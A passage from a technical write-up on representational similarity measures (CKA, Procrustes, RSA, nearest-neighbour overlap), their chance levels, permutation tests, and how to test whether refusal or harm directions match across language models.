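Each u is a list with one number per prompt, and the lists are perpendicular to one another. One u might follow prompt length and another prompt language. The eigenvalue λ of each u measures how much of the variation in the activations follows it. Projecting all the activations onto one principal component gives the corresponding u multiplied by √λ.

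Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half harmless, and models A and B share ten patterns, each with eigenvalue 1. Model A also has an eleventh pattern, with eigenvalue 0.1, which is positive on every harmful prompt and negative on every harmless one. Model B's eleventh pattern has the same eigenvalue but is perpendicular to A's. It might record whether the prompt contains a number. Harmful and harmless prompts then have the same average activation in B, so B has no difference-in-means harm direction.

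The ten shared patterns contribute 10 to ⟨K, L⟩ and the eleventh contributes nothing. Both ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ equal √(10 × 1² + 0.1²), so

CKA = 10 / 10.01 ≈ 0.999

For Procrustes, XᵀY has ten singular values of 1, and the total variation in each model is 10 + 0.1:

Procrustes similarity = 10 / 10.1 ≈ 0.990

RSA is no better. The harm pattern accounts for 1% of the total squared distance between prompts in A. If the other patterns are roughly Gaussian, the two models' squared distances also have a correlation of about 0.999.

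Cloos and colleagues derived the general rule by replacing one principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance. This lowers CKA by roughly the component's squared eigenvalue divided by the sum of all squared eigenvalues, and Procrustes similarity by the component's eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Replacing a component with a tenth of another's variance therefore lowers Procrustes similarity a tenth as much and CKA a hundredth as much.

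The weakness of a pattern is only part of the problem. If the harm pattern were as strong as the other ten, both scores would still be 10/11, or 0.91. Even a score that weighted every pattern equally would mostly reflect the ten unrelated to harm.

The Procrustes score in this example also depends on the formula. Cloos and colleagues also use an angular version, which converts the similarity to an angle and rescales it, and this gives the same pair of models 0.91. Gröger and colleagues' version subtracts the remaining distance from 1 and gives 0.86. A reader who sees only "Procrustes = 0.9" cannot tell which formula was used.

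### A shared harm direction barely raises it

Now suppose that the two models share only the harm pattern, with eigenvalue 0.1. Each also has ten patterns of eigenvalue 1, all perpendicular to the other model's. CKA is 0.01/10.01, about 0.001, and Procrustes similarity is 0.1/10.1, about 0.01. Yet a prompt's position along the harm direction in A exactly predicts its position in B, and the best rotation maps one harm direction onto the other. With a limited number of prompts, even unrelated activations overlap somewhat by chance, so in practice nobody could detect such a small contribution to the score.

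Strong shared patterns have the opposite effect. Suppose two models share only one pattern, with eigenvalue 100, perhaps because one oddly formatted prompt lands far from all the others in both. Each model's other ten patterns have eigenvalue 1. CKA is then 10,000/10,010, or 0.999, the same as for the models that shared ten patterns out of eleven. Procrustes similarity is 100/110, or 0.91. Because a single outlier can produce a high CKA, removing the most extreme prompts and recomputing the score is a useful check.

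*Geometric Stability* (2026) shows how heavily CKA and Procrustes scores depend on the largest components. The study generated activations whose components shrank steadily in size, deleted only the largest, and compared the result with the original. CKA dropped from 1 to 0.273 and the study's version of Procrustes to 0.389, although every other component was intact. Deleting the five largest lowered the scores to 0.043 and 0.108. A safety direction among the remaining components would have been perfectly preserved in both cases.

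### Tests with known answers

Experiments on trained networks support this. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 coordinates per layer. They deleted the smallest components first and compared each reduced version with the original. Their baseline was the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, to measure how much useful information each deletion destroyed.

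CKA exceeded the yardstick only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Procrustes exceeded it after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%. So a model could lose more than half of the probe's advantage over chance and still be no further from the original, measured by CKA, than a new training run would be.

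A measure that responds to weak components picks up random variation between seeds, which sits largely in those components, along with any real differences. Ding and colleagues also tested a measure based on canonical correlations, which allows any invertible linear map between the models and so gives weak components much more weight. It exceeded the yardstick at about 55%, with accuracy still at 75%. But it also put layer 7 of one training run further from layer 7 of another run than from any other layer in its own run.

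Ding and colleagues then correlated each measure with differences in what the networks could do. Across 140 versions of BERT's activations that differed in seed and number of deleted components, the rank correlation with the change in probe accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they varied the layer instead of deleting components, CKA did slightly better than Procrustes. Results on inputs unlike the training data were mixed. For 100 BERT models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, the correlation with differences in accuracy on one such test was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. For 100 smaller BERT models with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the correlation on a test of numerical reasoning was only 0.07 for Procrustes and 0.12 for CKA. This inconsistency matters to safety researchers because they care about unusual inputs more than most researchers do,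 although neither test involved refusal.

According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Davari and colleagues (2022) changed CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes. So neither a high nor a low CKA proves whether two networks are functionally similar.

Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. At each step, they trained a decoder on the artificial data to see whether it contained the information the animals needed for their task. In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still identified which one the monkey was attending to less accurately than it did from the real recordings.

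They also found no threshold for a good score that held across datasets. In one set of recordings, an angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough to capture most of the task information, but another required more than 0.8. Optimization may reach combinations of scores that training never produces, so these artificial datasets show what can happen at a high score rather than how often it happens in trained models.

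*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, with six tests of 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Some tests check whether a measure tracks differences in the models' outputs. Others use groups of models that differ from each other in a known aspect of training, and a measure does well if it rates two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

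The shortcut test by Klabunde and colleagues comes closest to the problem of detecting one direction. They added artificial clues to the training data that matched the correct label reliably for some groups of models and at random for others, so the groups should rely on the clues to different degrees. A measure that separates the groups perfectly scores 1. For BERT models that classify film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, Procrustes 0.43 and RSA 0.47. Scores across all measures ranged from 0.27 to 0.64, and the three measures that tied for the best score all compare nearest neighbours.

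On an image network and a network for graph data, however, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all scored 1.00 in the same test. These measures can evidently detect a difference in one feature when that difference reshapes the whole space. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may well reorganize its final layer around that shortcut, and Klabunde and colleagues used only the final layer. There is less reason to expect a refusal direction in the middle of a general-purpose chat model to reshape the whole space.

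A measure's overall ranking was a poor guide to its ranking on the shortcut test. CKA ranked first for language across all six tests, but 13th out of 24 on shortcuts in BERT (its overall rankings for images and graphs were eighth and eleventh). Preprocessing also made a large difference. Procrustes scored 0.49 at separating BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones when it scaled both matrices to the same size, and 0.86 when it didn't. The groups apparently differed in the overall size of their activations, and scaling removed that difference.

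### How the measures constrain one another

A near-perfect CKA does guarantee something. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if c is the CKA between two models, some combination of uniform scaling and rotation brings one model's activations close to the other's, with

squared error ≤ √(2r(1 − c)) × ‖L‖

where r is the number of dimensions in which the two Gram matrices differ after scaling.

In the eleven-pattern example, r is 2, 1 − c is about 0.001 and ‖L‖ is about 3.16, so the squared error is at most 0.2. The actual squared error is also 0.2, out of a total variation of 10.1, and it comes entirely from the two eleventh patterns. The guarantee is therefore as tight as possible for these models, but it still allows the harm direction to be missing altogether.

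In larger spaces, the guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose ten patterns of eigenvalue 1 dominate the activations but the Gram matrices differ slightly in 1,000 dimensions. At a CKA of 0.99, the bound is about 14, which exceeds the total variation of roughly 10, so even predicting the average activation for every prompt would satisfy it. The result is therefore consistent with an experiment by Cloos and colleagues, who optimized CKA and angular Procrustes scores together against one set of recordings. They found that a high angular Procrustes score forced a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could still vary widely when CKA was high.

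Conversely, closely related models can have a low CKA. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two features and differ only in how many copies of each feature they hold. One has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. An invertible linear map converts either network's activations exactly into the other's, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Their Procrustes similarity for ten copies is 0.57.

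RSA has the same weakness. Yamins and Nayebi show that the feature weights in CKA also appear in a version of RSA based on dot products, so the two scores should tend to rise and fall together, though they can still rank models differently. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who found a correlation of 0.64 between RSA and CKA across many models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also found only moderate agreement between linear CKA and RSA. Switching CKA to a kernel that emphasizes nearby points changed its results, and narrower kernels changed them more. Agreement between two of these scores is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because both draw on much of the same information.

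A score shows that model B contains some of A's harm pattern only if it exceeds the highest score B could reach without the pattern. If B lacks the pattern but matches A in every other respect, CKA is √(10/10.01), or 0.9995, and Procrustes similarity is √(10/10.1), or 0.995. In this example, CKA would therefore have to be accurate to four decimal places. A study that reports a whole-space score as evidence about a direction could calculate these limits from model A's eigenvalues, and would usually find that the score has no bearing on the question.

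### The choice of prompts can matter more than the measure

All these scores depend on the choice of prompts. Khaous and Wisniewski investigated this with vowels, because phoneticians already know how vowels are arranged acoustically, which gives a known answer to check a model against. They scored how well 27 representations of speech, including trained models, untrained networks and simple spectral features, reproduced the acoustic layout in 15 languages. They mainly measured the gap between pretrained models and the spectral features.

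In English, the only language in the sample with 28 vowel categories, they repeatedly drew random subsets of the categories and recalculated this gap. Two analysts who each picked five categories would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap they are trying to measure is only 0.0545. Going from five categories to 28 moved the average gap by only 0.005.

The choice of measure had less influence. CKA, RSA and Procrustes all favoured the pretrained models, and their rankings of all 27 representations had pairwise correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. However, much of this agreement came from the easy contrast between trained networks and controls. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

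The study's title is somewhat stronger than its results. With a typical number of vowels, the choice of categories affected the size of the gap more than the choice of measure did, but it affected the ranking of models less. The ranking became unreliable only with very few categories. At five categories, the rankings of the 16 representations from two random draws had an average correlation of 0.31. These figures come from vowels, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for harmful prompts. The same problem applies to them, though, because each measure takes the set of inputs as given.

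Models C and D from the first section illustrate this for a harm direction. Model C weights intent and wording 4 to 1, and model D weights them 1 to 4. On the original dataset, harmful prompts are high on both and harmless prompts are low on both, so each model gives all the harmful prompts one activation and all the harmless prompts another. CKA, RSA and Procrustes similarity are therefore all exactly 1. On the broader set, where wording and intent vary independently, the same two models have a CKA of 32/257, or 0.12, and a Procrustes similarity of 8/17, or 0.47.

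Prompts chosen to bring out harm make the harm pattern large enough to affect the score, but if they differ in only one way, any two models that react to the difference will look alike. A better set also varies the things that usually accompany harm, such as alarming words, length and topic, independently of harm. Researchers should publish the prompts themselves, because a description of them is not enough. Khaous and Wisniewski found that four summary statistics of how widely a set of vowels was spread accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their results.

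The choice of layer also matters. Khaous and Wisniewski found that picking each model's best layer, instead of comparing layers at the same relative depth, accounted for 46% of the typical advantage of deep models over simple baselines. Refusal studies also select the layer that works best, so a similarity score between two such layers has the same problem.

### What each measure can add to a claim about one direction

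CKA and RSA are most useful before anyone compares directions. They are a reasonable way to find comparable depths in two models, provided that the researcher uses separate prompts for this step. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, CKA could match layer 7 of one BERT run with layer 7 of another rather than with layers a few steps away. In *ReSi*, the scores for CKA, RSA and Procrustes all fell consistently as two BERT layers got further apart. RSA is safer if the models scale large distances differently, and CKA is safer if the sizes of those distances are meaningful.

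Mutual nearest neighbours can add a check on local structure. If the prompts include close variants of the same request, some harmful and some not, this measure may reveal changes in which variants sit together that CKA does not. The good results from nearest-neighbour measures on shortcuts in BERT are encouraging, but they come from one dataset and one architecture.

Unlike CKA and RSA, Procrustes produces a rotation between the two models. A researcher can use it to map a direction from one model into the other and compare it with the direction found there. The overall Procrustes score is a poor guide to whether this will work for a particular direction, as both versions of the eleven-pattern example show, so researchers have to test the direction itself.

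The three measures can also be applied to a single direction. Projecting each model's activations onto that model's native direction gives one score per prompt in each model. CKA is then the square of the correlation between the two models' scores, and Procrustes similarity is the absolute value of that correlation. RSA compares the gaps between prompts' scores. None of the three shows whether the directions agree in sign, so the ordinary correlation is the better choice. It needs no alignment map, and harm is no longer one of eleven patterns influencing the result.

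Any two detectors that separate harmful from harmless prompts will have correlated scores, even if they agree on nothing else. Suppose the two classes lie four standard deviations apart in each model, and the scores within each class are uncorrelated between models. Over a balanced set of prompts, the correlation is still 0.8. Researchers should therefore compute the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts, where agreement means that the models also rank prompts similarly within a class. Noise in either native direction lowers these correlations, just as it lowers a cosine, so they also need a reliability ceiling.

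## How similar do unrelated representations look by chance?

A similarity score has a floor as well as the ceiling set by noise. The floor is the score two models would reach if they had nothing in common, and for CKA it can be 0.80 or higher. To find it, researchers need a null model, which is a stated way to generate the scores expected if the claimed relationship did not exist.

Gröger and colleagues attribute the high similarity scores that unrelated representations get by chance to activations having many dimensions relative to the number of prompts, and to researchers often reporting the best score from many pairs of layers. They correct for this with a permutation test, which works with any similarity measure.

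### Many dimensions, few prompts

Suppose two models are unrelated, and each gives every prompt an activation of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix K are the squared lengths of the activations, which are close to d. The other entries are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √d.

In the numerator of CKA, ⟨K, L⟩, the products of off-diagonal entries cancel on average, because the signs in one model have nothing to do with the signs in the other. On the diagonal every entry is positive, so nothing cancels, and n prompts contribute about nd². The denominator contains the same diagonal terms plus roughly n² off-diagonal terms of size d. Ignoring the small effect of centering,

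expected CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,024 prompts and a width of 4,096, the score is 4,096/5,120, or 0.80. It is high only because each prompt has a large dot product with itself in both models.

The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours, by contrast, does not depend on width. If the models are unrelated, each of a prompt's k nearest neighbours in model B has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in model A, where n is the number of prompts. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected fraction of shared neighbours is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

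| Prompts | Chance CKA at width 4,096 | Chance neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Width inflates Procrustes similarity too. When there are far more dimensions than prompts, random activations are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can map one set of them almost exactly onto another, however the prompts are paired. RSA's chance level, by contrast, stayed near zero at every width in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

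The score is also inflated when two models do share something. Suppose their true CKA, measured over unlimited prompts, is 0.25. If the shared part is spread evenly over the dimensions, the expected score is about (d + 0.25n)/(d + n). For the same width and number of prompts, this is 0.85, only 0.05 above the score for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting, if the number of prompts is fixed, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true CKA.

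Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so 0.80 overstates the problem for trained models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of the prompt pairing:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of a centered Gram matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It measures how many dimensions the activations effectively vary along. PR is 10 if ten components vary equally and the rest don't vary, and close to 1 if one component dominates. For evenly spread random activations, the formula again gives about d/(d + n).

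The representations in the BLOOMZ and LLaMA-1 language models have thousands of coordinates, but their participation ratios were far smaller. When Shi and colleagues compared these models with vision models on 1,024 image–caption pairs, the CKA needed to beat chance at the 5% level was between about 0.14 and 0.22, even after a search over all layers.

Effective dimension matters more than width. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to 128 principal components, the relationship between CKA and model size barely changed. Gröger and colleagues, however, found that the chance level rose with width within two families of vision models, with a correlation of 0.88. Both results make sense if wider models in a family tend to spread their activations over more dimensions. A researcher can calculate the average chance score from each model separately before comparing them.

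### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the highest would exceed the average by a little over three standard deviations by chance. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, which makes the effect smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances for a high score.

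Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only random numbers. The highest CKA across layer pairs rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest corrected score did not remove the inflation, because the selection came after the correction.

In trained models, the number of layer pairs seems to matter much less than which layers the search includes. Shi and colleagues examined 80,960 layer pairs from 136 pairs of vision and language models. After shuffling, the highest score across layer pairs was on average only 0.00006 above the average score of the highest-scoring single pair. The chance level therefore came almost entirely from the layers with the largest effective dimension. This was a post hoc analysis of CKA, and other measures may behave differently.

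### The permutation test

The remedy of Gröger and colleagues applies the whole procedure, including the search over layers, to data in which any relationship between the models is gone:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the prompts in model B, so that A's activation for one prompt is now paired with B's activation for another. Use the same shuffle at every layer of B.
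3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, K times in all.
5. Compare T with the K shuffled scores.

Shuffling leaves each model's own geometry intact, including its effective dimension, and breaks only the link between the models. Using one shuffle for all layers also preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers of B. If each layer were shuffled separately, the layers would behave like separate models, and the highest shuffled score would no longer be a fair comparison for T.

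The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at or above T) / (K + 1)

The 1 counts the real pairing, which is one of the possible pairings, so p can never be zero. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/501, or about 0.002.

A p-value does not measure how similar the models are, so Gröger and colleagues also define a calibrated score. They sort the K + 1 scores, including T, and take a high one as the threshold τ. For a 5% test with 500 shuffles, τ is the 476th smallest of the 501 scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

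calibrated score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ

For the largest BLOOMZ model in the study by Shi and colleagues, the highest CKA averaged 0.384 across 17 vision models and the threshold averaged 0.184. These averages give a calibrated score of about 0.25.

Squaring every score would change the calibrated score but not the p-value, which depends only on the order of the scores. A calibrated CKA of 0.25 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.25 therefore do not represent the same amount of similarity.

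In simulations with unrelated representations, the test gave false positives at most 5% of the time, as intended. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For CKA, this took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card, because shuffling only reorders an existing Gram matrix.

### When the prompts are related

The test assumes exchangeability. If the models are unrelated, every pairing of their activations must be equally likely:

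P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y)) for every shuffle π

Related prompts break this condition. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests, each in ten paraphrases, and two otherwise unrelated models each give all the paraphrases of a request the same activation, a list of 100 independent random numbers. The paraphrases add no new information, so the expected CKA is the same as for 100 prompts, 100/(100 + 100) = 0.50. Shuffling the 1,000 prompts individually separates the paraphrases of each request and gives an average CKA of only 0.05. By comparison, 0.50 would look like strong evidence of a relationship, although all the models share is that both give paraphrases the same activation.

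The solution is to keep each group together when shuffling. Here, shuffling whole requests along with their ten paraphrases brings the shuffled average back to about 0.50. Safety datasets often need this because many contain rewordings of the same request or prompts made from a template.

When a permutation test uses both harmful and harmless prompts, an unrestricted shuffle pairs some harmful prompts in one model with harmless prompts in the other. The null hypothesis is then that the two models do not even share the division between harmful and harmless, and the test will probably reject it for any two models trained to refuse harmful requests. Shuffling prompts only within each group preserves the division and tests whether the models agree on anything further. A report of a permutation test should therefore state which shuffles the researchers allowed.

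### Correcting CKA with a formula

For CKA, a formula can remove the average inflation without any shuffling. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so the correction sets them to zero. It then replaces ⟨K, L⟩ with

U(K, L) = [⟨K, L⟩ + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

S_K and S_L are the sums of all the entries in K and L. R is the sum, over all prompts, of the prompt's row sum in K times its row sum in L. The terms with S and R perform the centering. Corrected CKA is U(K, L)/√(U(K, K) × U(L, L)).

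Shi and colleagues prove that corrected CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n prompts. With 1,024 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.0014, so a corrected CKA of 0.01 is about seven standard deviations above chance even though it represents almost no similarity.

Gröger and colleagues compared their calibrated CKA with two published corrections. It closely matched the correction by Murphy and colleagues (2024), both for unrelated activations and for activations with a shared signal. The correction by Chun and colleagues (2025) stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a shared signal, and fluctuated widely around zero when there was none. However, Chun and colleagues' method corrects for dependence between coordinates, which the simulated activations did not have, so the comparison did not test its intended use.

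A corrected CKA is a sensible default when the researcher has chosen the layers in advance. The correction does not account for a search over layers, since the highest of many scores that average zero will usually be above zero. It also applies only to CKA, while shuffling works equally well for Procrustes similarity or nearest neighbours.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim that models converge shows how much the choice of null model can matter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Its main evidence was that more capable language models had a higher neighbour overlap with vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible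 1, though this is about 16 times the chance level for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. The paper left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the highest score over all layers and the language model's capability ranking, before and after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, though the Procrustes result comes from only 48 pairs. For mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10, it was 0.85 before and 0.84 after.

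They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The distances between neighbours did not seem to converge either. When they used a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close items, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance.

Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about overall geometry. Across their 136 pairs, which used fewer language models, calibration lowered the correlation for CKA only from 0.49 to 0.43. They also looked at four families of language models separately and measured how closely CKA followed model size within each, averaging the rank correlations over the vision models:

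| Language models | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When Shi and colleagues searched for the best layers, calibration removed or reversed the trend in three of the four families, but the trend stayed positive in all four when they fixed the layers in advance. The BLOOMZ results suggest why. The highest score and the threshold both rose by 0.048 from the smallest model to the largest, but the highest scores came mostly from the last tenth of the language model's layers, and the highest chance levels mostly from its first two layers. Calibration was therefore subtracting a chance level that belonged to other layers. When Shi and colleagues instead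 subtracted the chance threshold for the layers with the highest score, the trend returned, at 0.76.

The same change did not restore the trend in LLaMA-1, so this explanation is incomplete. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three models each, too few for a significant trend. The permutation test's p-value is still valid in all these cases because it accounts for the search. The calibrated score is harder to interpret when the highest score and the threshold come from different layers, which is a good reason to choose the layers beforehand on separate data.

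The two studies also differ on corrected CKA, although both calculated it with the same estimator. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues, using 187 pairs, found almost no change, from 0.37 to 0.36. Shi and colleagues' result is expected, because corrected CKA already has a chance level of zero at every pair of layers, but nobody has explained the drop that Gröger and colleagues found.

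Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values before comparing models. Shi and colleagues examined the trend across BLOOMZ models at the middle layers after subtracting the average shuffled score. With capping, the trend was 0.84 for neighbour overlap and 0.70 for CKA. Without capping, it was −0.92 and −1.00, respectively. Shuffling cannot reveal this dependence, because the real and shuffled scores go through the same preprocessing.

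Another reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the surviving agreement is really local. It compared models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. After calibration, the share of links that two models have in common generally rose with capability, which the paper took as evidence of global convergence. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so most of this evidence repeats the neighbour result. You, Jang and colleagues also found that the trend flattened when they required the lengths of the shared links to match, which agrees with Gröger and colleagues' finding about distances.

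Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the neighbour agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the dataset, so an item's "nearest" neighbours may share only its broad category. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That overlap is very small but still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger datasets.

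Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall comes from the finer scale of the comparison. The overlap was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset. They also found that pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds lost almost none of their overlap as the dataset grew. Language models of the same design evidently agree in much finer detail than a language model and a vision model do.

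Gröger and colleagues are right that raw similarity scores from models of different sizes are not comparable. Researchers have not yet settled whether overall geometry converges as models improve, because the answer changes with the choice of layers, preprocessing and models.

### The limits of rejecting "no relationship"

All 204 pairs of vision and language models passed the permutation test at the 5% level, both for CKA and for neighbour overlap. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. The dispute is only about whether similarity grows with capability.

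If a vision model and a language model easily pass the shuffling test, two language models will pass it on almost any varied set of prompts, because both need to represent a text's language, topic and length to predict it. Shuffling might pair one model's activation for a question about Python with the other's activation for a request for a poem, and almost any real correspondence will score higher than these mismatched pairs.

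The earlier example of models with eleven patterns shows why passing the shuffle test isn't evidence that two models share a safety direction. The real CKA was 0.999 when B lacked A's weak harm pattern, and it would be 1 if B had it. Each model's participation ratio is about 10.2, so with 200 prompts the average shuffled CKA is only 10.2/199, or about 0.05. Both real scores are far above anything shuffling is likely to produce, so the p-value with 500 shuffles is about 0.002 whether or not B represents harm. To test whether the harm direction itself matches, a researcher has to compare it with other directions in the same two models.

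## How closely would an arbitrary direction match across models?

A close match between two models' refusal directions means little unless other directions from the same models match less closely. It is easy to find a closer match than random vectors give, but much harder to find a closer one than ordinary concepts give, because once the models' representation spaces are aligned, the difference between "dog" and "cat" points almost the same way in different language models.

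### Two ways to score a match

The first statistic is the aligned cosine, which is the cosine similarity between model A's transported direction and model B's native direction. The second is the projection correlation, the map-free comparison from the section on CKA. It is the correlation between the two models' scores for the same prompts, where each model's scores are projections onto its own direction.

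The cosine similarity and the projection correlation can differ widely, because the correlation gives more weight to components along which the activations vary more. Suppose two models have identical activations, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and their directions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The cosine is −0.5, but the projection correlation is 0.94, since nearly all the variation in both sets of projections comes from the first axis. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

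In an appendix to their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues apply the second statistic to refusal directions from separate pretraining runs. Two copies of one run, given safety training in different orders, had refusal directions with an average raw cosine of 0.95. For runs on the same data with different seeds, the average was −0.02, as expected if their axes are unrelated. At one fixed layer and token position, the projection correlations for the three pairings of runs were 0.42, 0.59 and 0.67 after correction for noise. The runs agree to some extent, but arbitrary directions would too, and a null model is needed to find out how much.

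The main candidates, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Null model | What it preserves | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | The number of dimensions | The directions are not two arbitrary vectors |
| Covariance-matched random vectors | Which components vary most | The match is more than a shared tendency to lie along the strongest components |
| Shuffled labels | The prompts and the recipe | The harm labels matter, not just the prompts |
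| Unrelated concepts | A meaningful contrast | The match is specific to harm, or closer than usual for a concept |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the words in the prompts | Training produced the match |
| Models without safety training | Everything learned in pretraining | Safety training contributed to the match |

### Random vectors

An isotropic random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine between two such vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For a model of width 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations above chance, even though the vectors are 87° apart.

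*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) illustrates how easily a direction can beat random vectors. Ablating a concept's direction removed on average 66% of the separation between the concept's positive and negative examples, and the typical effect was about 2,550 times that of ablating a random direction. A random vector's expected squared overlap with any fixed direction is 1/d, where d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, any direction that removed 66% of a separation would beat random ones by about 2,700 to 1, so the reported ratio mostly reflects the model's width, as the paper acknowledges.

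Real activations do not spread evenly over their dimensions, and neither do directions computed from them. A better null model draws random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, so that they tend to lie along the components that vary most. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the squared dot product of two such vectors averages Σλᵢ², and the squared length of each averages Σλᵢ. The typical size of their cosine is therefore about

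√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√PR, where PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here PR, the participation ratio from the previous section, replaces the width. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives the same replacement for a quite different application.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained transformers of width 768 and found about 25 effective dimensions in the layers that do most of the intermediate computation. With 25 effective dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.20, whatever the width. An aligned cosine of 0.30 between two models of width 4,096 would be 19 standard deviations above chance under the isotropic null, but 1.5 if the models had 25 effective dimensions. The number of effective dimensions, measured by the participation ratio, also varied with depth in Oskin's models, from about ten in the middle to 70 or more at the last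 layer. The standard deviation would therefore range from about 0.32 in the middle to 0.12 or less at the last layer.

The chance level does not necessarily fall as models get wider. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the residual stream closest to the next-token prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and this number did not grow with width. These figures describe parts of the stream, so anyone testing a direction should compute the ratio for the layer and prompts being tested.

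*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed generating such vectors by taking the difference between two synthetic activations, drawn with the mean and covariance of real ones, or between two real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the second method, with randomly paired activations, as a control that matches contrastive directions in everything except meaning. In both methods, the subtraction removes the mean activation, as it does in a difference-in-means direction.

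### Shuffled labels

The next null model keeps the real prompts and the difference-in-means method but assigns the "harmful" and "harmless" labels at random. The result of comparing two models depends on whether both get the same shuffled labels, so a report should state whether they did.

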